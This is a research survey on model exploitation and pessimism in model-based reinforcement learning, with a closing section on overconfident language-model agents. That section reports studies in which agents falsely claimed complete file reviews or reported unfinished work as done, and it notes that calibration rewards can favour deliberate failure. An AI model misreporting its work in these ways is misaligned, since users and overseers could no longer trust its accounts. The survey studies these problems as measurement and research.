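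Across five simulators and two base policies, DRILL averaged a success rate 13.1 percentage points higher than WMPO, whose model learns to predict pixels, and 7.9 points higher than RLVR-World, which rewards correct predictions. DRILL's model had 17% more pixel error on the next frame. DRILL also used simulator episodes that WMPO doesn't need, and it wasn't tested on physical robots. The convergence guarantee covers training the model against one fixed policy, but not training in which both change together.

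Another version uses no extra simulator episodes. It measures the model's errors against recorded demonstrations, but weights each error by how well the action did in imagined episodes. The weight is negative for actions that did worse than average, so training can make the model less accurate about them. The model's own predictions therefore affect how its errors are weighted. Kang and colleagues show that this version approximates the full one only under conditions that are less likely to hold when actions have important effects many steps later.

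### What each player maximises

In a fourth arrangement, the model plays against the policy. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement when the agent has only a fixed dataset. Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that training the model to raise the imagined return is risky in this setting because no new data can reveal the model's errors. They instead train the model to lower the policy's return as far as a KL limit around the maximum-likelihood model allows.

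The table compares the four arrangements. In all of them, the policy learns mainly from episodes the model generates. The last column gives the model's prediction, with plenty of data, for option A, whose true mean is 2.

| Arrangement | Policy maximises | Model maximises | Data that determine the model's score | Prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (MnM) | a lower bound on the log of the real return | the same bound | generated transitions, with a penalty learned from real ones | 2.5 |
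| Separate (PAL and MAL) | return in the model | accuracy | real transitions from the policy | 2 |
| Bilevel (OMD in its basic form, DRILL) | return in the model | real return of the resulting policy | real episodes, or a simulator in their place | anything below 2.3 |
| Adversarial (Chen and colleagues) | return in the model | the negative of that return, within a limit | generated episodes, with a limit set by recorded data | 1.5 if the KL limit is 0.144 |

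Predicting good outcomes improves the objective only for the cooperative model. The adversarial model's objective improves when it predicts bad outcomes, and without the KL limit its training would be just as disconnected from reality.

#### An adversary that follows

Chen and colleagues make the policy the leader, so the model must learn fastest. A multiplier that enforces the KL limit is updated more slowly, and the policy learns slowest. They criticise RAMBO, an earlier adversarial method, for alternating the model and policy updates as if neither player led.

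They tested their algorithm, ROMBRL, on 12 simulated locomotion datasets, adding 5% noise to the movements when the finished policies ran. It averaged 77.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. MOBILE, the best competitor, scored 70.7, and RAMBO scored 55.8. On the nine tasks with published results for noiseless conditions, MOBILE scored 95.9 and ROMBRL 92.8. A policy trained to handle worse conditions than the data suggest can be expected to score slightly lower when those conditions don't occur.

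It is less clear that the leader's extra gradient term explains the result. On one task, simple alternation had the lowest return, a response term that ignored changes in the multiplier helped slightly, and the full version did much better. But the full term can help only before the model reaches its best response to the policy. At that point the term is exactly zero, because the two players have opposite objectives and a small change in the model no longer alters the worst case.

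## Ensembles and pessimism as defences

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect new data to correct its model. Around 2020, researchers adapted defences designed for agents that can collect data, and added pessimism, which means lowering the predicted value wherever the model might be wrong.

### Several models and short rollouts

A planner that searches a single model's predictions tends to choose plans whose returns the model overestimates. PETS (Chua et al., 2018) trains an ensemble of models on the same data and scores each candidate plan by its average return across them. ME-TRPO (Kurutach et al., 2018) also uses an ensemble, and trains a policy on transitions generated by randomly chosen members. It stops updating the policy when too few of the models predict further improvement.

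If the ensemble members' errors are independent, averaging their predictions removes much of the optimism. In the earlier search over a thousand actions that each return 1, the highest prediction was about 2.6. Averaging five independent members cuts the errors' standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.22 and the highest prediction to about 1.7, so the agent chooses option B, which is certain to return 2.3.

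MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) also uses an ensemble but limits how long the policy can act inside it. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, which gives errors little time to compound. If the model and reality diverge with probability 0.01 at each step, as in the simulation lemma, about 5% of five-step rollouts will diverge, compared with about 63% of hundred-step rollouts. A learned value function must estimate the return after the last step.

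*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested MBPO on fixed datasets with and without its ensemble. The ensemble raised the average return from 2,247 to 5,598 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 500 to 1,022 on a Walker2D dataset, though with only three seeds. But MBPO was still unreliable offline. On another HalfCheetah dataset, which included an expert's runs, it scored 9.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

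### MOPO's penalty for uncertainty

MOPO keeps MBPO's short rollouts and subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The guarantee starts from an exact formula for the prediction gap. Suppose policy $\pi$ acts in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. At $j = 0$ the expected return is $J_p(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows it approaches $J_q(\pi)$. Raising $j$ by one replaces a single real transition with a modelled one. The effect of that replacement on the value of the next state is

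$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')],$$

where $V$ is the real value of following $\pi$. Adding up all the replacements gives

$$J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The average runs over the states that the policy visits in the model, so it covers exactly the places an exploiting policy would go.

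The agent can't compute $G$, but it can bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $|G|$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between $q$ and $p$. If $u(s,a)$ is always at least this distance and $\lambda = \gamma\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then the penalised return $\tilde J(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the real return of every policy.

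Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the path of $\pi$ in the model. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_p(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \;=\; J_q(\pi) - \lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \;\ge\; J_p(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step uses the lower bound, the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\tilde J$, and the last uses the limit on the gap again. If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, the model should be accurate along $\pi$'s path, so $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ should be small and MOPO should do at least nearly as well as $\pi$.

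#### The assumption that fails

This defence depends on $u$ being at least as large as the model's real error for every state and action, which nobody can check without knowing the true dynamics. In MOPO, each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. Yu and colleagues say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

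They also tune $\lambda$ by hand. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the theorem requires $\lambda = 99$, while their runs on the standard datasets used values from 0.5 to 5. These values aren't directly comparable to 99 because the practical $u$ has a different scale, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the runs.

#### A penalty that reverses a choice

Suppose an ensemble of five models scores option B and an untried plan C, and $u$ is the spread of the models' predictions.

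| Plan | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.3 from all five | 2.3 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| C | 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4, 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.85 | 2.38 | 1.95 |

The agent switches from C to B when $\lambda$ passes 0.59. This raises its return by 1.3 if C really returns 1, but lowers it by 0.5 if C really returns 2.8.

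In the first case the agent chooses correctly even though the guarantee fails. C's score of 1.95 is above its real return of 1, because all five models overestimate that return and their spread of 0.85 is less than half the real error of 1.8.

#### When the penalty mattered

Yu and colleagues found that the penalty mattered most when the agent had to do something new. In one test, the data came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, but the agent was now rewarded for running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO averaged 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. On a HalfCheetah dataset with the original task, the two versions did equally well.

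They also tried a penalty computed from the model's true error, which they could get from the simulator. It raised the HalfCheetah return from 6,406 to 6,984 but did slightly worse than the practical penalty on a jumping task. So the practical estimate worked well in these tests, even though it has no guarantee.

### MOReL's halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It trains four models and treats an action as unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a threshold. In the agent's imagined world, an unknown action leads to a halt state, where the agent stays permanently and receives a large negative reward at every step.

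How much can this cost? Suppose the agent knows the starting states and plans perfectly in this altered world. Its loss compared with the best real policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right].$$

Rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\alpha$ is the largest model error in the known region, and $T$ is the time at which $\pi^*$ first takes an unknown action. More data shrink the first term. The second depends on whether the data cover what the best policy does. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, returns can differ by at most 200. The second term is 181 if the best policy leaves the known region at step 10, and about 10 if it leaves at step 300. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better.

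In the experiments, a planner without the halt state often found a decent policy, but on three of the four simulated robots the policy's real return fell after a few hundred more updates. With the halt state, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the altered model never went far above the real return.

MOReL's cut-off is harsher than MOPO's penalty. A MOPO agent can cross a short unfamiliar stretch and be penalised only for those steps, while a MOReL agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder cut-off, which ends the imagined episode and sets all later rewards to zero. This deters the agent only where it could otherwise expect positive rewards, and it encourages the agent to end the episode early if every further step would bring a negative reward.

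### RAMBO's hostile model

RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't estimate uncertainty. It trains the model to fit the data and also to lower the current policy's return, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\log q(s' \mid s,a)\right] + \lambda\, J_q(\pi).$$

The dynamics loss in *Optimistic World Models* has the same form as this one, but with the opposite sign on the return. In the pessimistic version, the first term limits the distortion where data are plentiful, but where there are none, the model can predict bad outcomes with little penalty, so the policy learns to avoid those regions.

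Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe both MOPO and RAMBO as versions of one problem:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}}\, J_q(\pi).$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over $\mathcal{M}$, the set of models that agree with the data. UCRL2, an exploratory algorithm, instead plans with the most favourable model that agrees with the data.

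### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic model can be as wrong about the gamble as an optimistic one. VMBPO multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\eta R}$, and setting $\eta = -1$ reverses the distortion. The model then gives a return of 3 from option A a probability of only 0.12 and predicts 1.24 on average. Adding the KL charge of 0.33 for this distortion gives A a value of

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-R}\right] = 1.57.$$

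The agent rightly prefers B at 2.3. But it would also prefer a sure 1.8, and so lose an average of 0.2 each time it faced that choice. As with VMBPO's optimism, more data wouldn't help. RAMBO's loss has the same effect if $\lambda$ stays fixed. At $\lambda = 1$ the prediction is 1.38, as far below the true value of 2 as the prediction under the fixed reward bias was above it.

MOPO's practical penalty also has this fault, because a network's predicted standard deviation includes the randomness of the outcomes. The best-fitting normal distribution for A has a standard deviation of 1, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ MOPO values A at 1.5. A penalty based on disagreement would disappear, because ensemble members with enough data on A all predict an average of 2.

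Penalising disagreement has a different drawback, which Ni and colleagues show with two slot-machine arms. The dataset covers only the left arm, which pays half the time. After training, the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the right arm as for the left. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays left, even if the right arm pays 90% of the time, so it wins about 50 of every 100 plays instead of 90. An agent that learns by maximum likelihood can also get stuck this way through bad luck, but a large enough penalty makes it certain.

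### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

The members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture and learn from the same data. They differ in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. If the data never shows a robot slipping on a wet floor, all the members may predict that the robot will stay upright.

Suppose each member's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average over $N$ members then has an error with variance

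$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. In the search over a thousand actions, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, five members lower the highest prediction from 2.62 to 2.48. Even an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.45, so the agent still passes over B for an action that returns 1. Disagreement also understates the error, because it measures only the part that the members don't share. That part has a standard deviation of 0.22, while the error in the average of a very large ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.45.

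Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well several uncertainty estimates track the real error. They first tested models on data from policies other than those that produced the training data. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined step of these policies in the simulator to get the true outcome. The table gives rank correlations between estimated uncertainty and real error, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

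| Estimate of uncertainty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

These estimates are informative, but on HalfCheetah they were noticeably worse at detecting the errors that matter most. Two other estimates from the literature were nearly useless there, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.13.

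Even the rank correlation of 0.61 may overstate how well disagreement tracks error. The exploiting policies had trained without a penalty, so they gained nothing extra from errors that the ensemble missed. A policy trained against the penalty does, because an action with a large error and little disagreement looks both rewarding and safe. A rank correlation also can't show that the estimate is never smaller than the error, which MOPO's theorem requires. Lu and colleagues found that even the better uncertainty estimates could be low far from the data. This is dangerous if the ensemble's members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, though harmless if the model generalises well.

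### The methods fail with a perfect model

Methods that penalise uncertainty can fail even when the model is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. This makes the uncertainty penalties zero, so the methods that add them to MBPO's procedure become identical. They failed on most datasets. The table shows scores for MOBILE, the leading penalty method in the paper's comparison, and RAVL, the paper's own method, on three datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark.

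| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2D, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Short rollouts cause this. Suppose every rollout lasts five steps and the agent can reach a state $D$ only on the fifth. The algorithm uses its estimate of $D$'s value to update the value of the state before $D$. But no rollout continues from $D$, so nothing corrects that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads backwards through the updates, and the policy learns to head for $D$. Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach".

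This explanation was tested in a simple two-dimensional world, where supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the problem completely. On the benchmark, false rewards from the model couldn't have caused the failure. Imagined rewards would have had to be around a hundred million to explain the value estimates, but they stayed below 10.

Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where a learned model is also most uncertain. Sims and colleagues found that uncertainty about dynamics and uncertainty about values rise together, and concluded that uncertainty penalties had helped by accidentally fixing the values. RAVL addresses the values directly by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate, so it is still pessimistic, but about values instead of dynamics.

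So when an offline agent collapses without a penalty, as MOPO's did on the 30-degree task, the collapse doesn't prove that the agent exploited errors in the dynamics. The Doom agent and the maze planner are still examples of exploitation, because the Doom agent played whole imagined episodes without any value estimates and the maze planner scored plans by their predicted distance from the goal. Sims and colleagues also note that learned models of the main benchmark tasks are very accurate, and that dynamics errors could matter more elsewhere.

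### Long rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts cause the problem, longer ones should help. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 50 in the value of the last state adds 47.5 to the estimate at the start of a five-step rollout, but only 2.5 at the start of a 300-step one. Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that longer rollouts usually improved results when combined with larger penalties, whereas Ni and colleagues use long rollouts without the penalty.

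Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and maximises the average return over them, instead of the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[J_q(\pi)\right].$$

Each rollout uses a single model throughout. The policy has a memory, so during an episode it can learn from the results of its actions which kind of world it is in. With the two slot-machine arms, it tries the unseen arm a few times and then settles on whichever arm is better. If the unseen arm is worse, the agent loses a little by trying it.

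A rollout continues until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. The value function then estimates the remaining return, whereas MOReL would send the agent to the halt state. Rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. To keep errors from growing over so many steps, the networks normalise their internal signals, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step.

Changing one setting at a time, Ni and colleagues measured the average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets:

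| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 |
| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 |
| Small penalty for disagreement ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty ($\lambda = 5$) | 57.4 |
| Rollouts stop at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement | 22.5 |

Stopping rollouts early did by far the most damage, and the value estimates became much too high, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

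But these results don't make pessimism obsolete. The best pessimistic method averaged 83.6 on the same datasets. On six tasks in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best model-based pessimistic method averaged 64.9. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY did best when the data were poor or fairly varied, and was weaker when they covered only a narrow range of decent behaviour. Its stopping rule is also a form of caution, since it keeps the agent from relying on the models far beyond the data.

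Ni and colleagues chose some settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment, which they describe as common practice. This is a further weakness of both NEUBAY and its rivals, because an agent with only a fixed dataset couldn't choose its penalty or learning rates this way.

### Larger world models

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalised reward to learned simulators for physical robots. It trains the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. The world model learns from recorded data by predicting many steps ahead, using each prediction as input for the next. The policy then trains on the model's predictions and loses reward on transitions where the model is uncertain because it lacks data. This is a better target than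 MOPO's original penalty, which also included uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

Ensembles need more compute as models grow. MOPO trained seven networks, but each had only four layers of 200 units. A hundred copies of a billion-parameter video model would be impractical for most groups.

Limiting the search is a defence that takes less computation, since it needs only one model. In the maze experiments of Liu and colleagues, picking the best of 100 plans from the proposal network, without adjusting any of them, reduced the real distance from the target to 20.2, compared with 22.8 at best for the long search. However, the method does not measure uncertainty and would pick a plan even if the model were wrong about all 100.

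## Language-model agents that overestimate their own success

A language-model agent usually has no separate world model that predicts its return. But researchers can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, then record whether it does. If success counts as a return of 1 and failure as 0, the average stated probability minus the success rate is a prediction gap. On programming tasks, this gap is often 30 percentage points or more.

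### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent running the same model estimated the probability of success before the attempt, from the task and the existing code, and again after seeing the finished patch. In another version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before answering.

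| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast before the attempt | Forecast after seeing the patch | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Large errors were more common when attempts failed. Of the failed attempts, 62% had been given a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the successful ones had been given less than a 30% chance.

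Overconfidence is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its tasks and always forecasts 30% is not overconfident, but its forecasts can't help anyone choose between tasks. If it instead forecast 90% before every success and 80% before every failure, it would rank its tasks perfectly but still be far too optimistic. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

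The agents in this study were poor at telling their successes from their failures. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. Seeing the finished work didn't help and may have hurt, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a setting it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

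Looking for bugs lowered the models' forecasts of success, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them equally for good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues nearly eliminated that model's calibration error with a simple formula, fitted to the results, that converts each stated probability into a more realistic one. Such a formula can't improve how the model ranks patches by likelihood of success. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more on failed patches, so it may have added real information.

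*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

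Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts affected decisions. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying \$1 for a correct program and costing \$1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its choices as the results came in, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. All the models chose more or less rationally given their own forecasts, so their poor decisions came from wrong predictions, like those of a planner with an optimistic world model.

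The two studies found different changes in confidence during long tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every action on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming problems, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence usually fell. Three quarters of the way through, the average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 was 17%, below its actual success rate, but forecasts had fallen slightly more for successful attempts than for failed ones. The studies may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished work to a separate agent. The models and tasks also differed.

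### Reports of work that wasn't done

An agent that says it has read a file it never opened is making a false report rather than a bad forecast, because the evidence against the claim is already in its record of actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

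Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows how they reported on those incomplete reviews, for seven of the twelve models individually and for all twelve combined.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
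| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports within the Claude or GPT families. Telling agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents made more reviews complete, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the experimenters had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

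These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also note that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards (the safety reports published with a model), and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card. They don't quote those companies' rates, so their results can't be compared with them.

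*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) shows how a false report can present a bad forecast as an established result. Of the claims it classifies, 235 (69.3%) overstate the success of the task. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different branch from the one the user had asked about. In 56 of the claims, the agent inferred from a limited check that the whole program would work. For example, one agent gave assurance that a program would start without hanging, although its test hadn't used the program's actual services.

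### Does training on outcomes make agents overconfident?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To test whether this training causes overconfidence, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, which the studies of finished models can't do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The last row of the table shows a version trained with an extra reward for accurate confidence.

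| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A similar rise in confidence on all questions can explain why outcome training appears to have improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it elsewhere. In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 on both kinds of test, as they would if the model claimed to be 100% sure of nearly every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with this. The same sum for the untrained model suggests an average confidence of about 93%, so training seems to have raised confidence by about 7 points on both kinds of test. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank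 on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by much more than 7 points, and it grew on the other questions because accuracy hardly changed.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. As Qwen3-8B was trained on problems with checkable answers, its average confidence rose and its calibration error on competition problems increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, adds that models trained this way often give assertive answers to questions they would previously have declined.

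Outcome training can increase overconfidence, but it isn't the only source. Before this training, the Qwen model was already about 93% sure of its answers, though only 40% of them were right. These experiments used small question-answering models. Making the same comparison for the large commercial agents would require versions from before and after their training.

### Three explanations, and the evidence for each

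One explanation is that nothing in training scores the forecast. If the reward depends only on the answer, an agent loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Damani and colleagues' experiment directly supports this, since adding a score for confidence greatly reduced the error, while rewarding correctness alone did not. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise argues that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and has to be trained for. But the missing score explains only why the error persists, not why the forecasts are too high, since an unscored forecast could just as easily be too low.

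Another explanation is that graders prefer confident wording, which would lead models to overstate their success. There is some direct evidence for this. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which human raters judged assertive answers to be more factual, and in which training on human ratings made models more convincing but didn't improve their correctness as much. They also cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation on the twelve models in their study. It also can't explain the result on HotpotQA, where a program checked the answers and the model didn't state its confidence during outcome training.

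A third possibility is that training favours transcripts of successful attempts, so the model learns what tends to happen when an attempt succeeds. VMBPO's model becomes optimistic in a similar way, by conditioning on success. Suppose an agent sounds confident in half its attempts and doubtful in the other half, and succeeds in 40% of the confident attempts and 20% of the doubtful ones. Two thirds of its successes then come from confident attempts. If it learns to imitate those successes, it will sound confident two thirds of the time, even if the wording has no effect on how well it does the work.

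An agent's transcripts also contain replies from outside, such as test results and web pages. Russo's argument that text generation is deterministic doesn't cover these replies, because the agent doesn't choose them. If the model also learns to predict them from successful transcripts, it will predict good replies too often. All of this is inference, since none of these studies isolates the effect. A direct test would be to train one model on successful transcripts and another on all transcripts, then compare their forecasts on new tasks.

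Rewarding a model for honesty in one setting may not make it honest in others. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. There is no comparable figure for models without this training, so the result doesn't prove that the training failed.

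### How a calibration reward works

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence. Suppose the answer really has probability $p$ of being correct. With probability $p$ the reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

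$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any difference between $q$ and $p$, so the best policy is to state $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. This reward rises with $p$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it states 100%.

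The choice of scoring rule matters. The logarithmic score also makes honesty optimal for a given answer, and it penalises a confident mistake much more heavily. Replacing the squared error with it gives an honest model an expected reward of

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.3$ this expected reward is about −0.31. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0, so giving such an answer earns more whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that calibration and correctness can be rewarded together if the scoring rule is bounded, which the logarithmic score is not. Rewarding calibration alone can also favor deliberate failure, even with the Brier score, because a model that always answers wrongly with zero confidence gets a perfect score.

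The proof compares the answers a model could give, not the methods it could use to reach them. Suppose an agent can choose between a method that succeeds 30% of the time but gives no sign of whether it worked, and one that succeeds 25% of the time but can be checked before the agent reports. The expected reward is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for the first method and 0.25 for the second, since checking lets the agent correctly state a confidence of 0 or 1 every time. The reward would favour the less successful method because its result is easier to predict. If the Brier term had a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, the expected rewards would be about 0.26 and 0.25, favouring the more successful method.

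#### Results and limits

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while losing less than one point of accuracy. Asking the outcome-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. It was less successful on unfamiliar questions, where the error was still 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that, on these questions, the model could be too confident in several contradictory answers.

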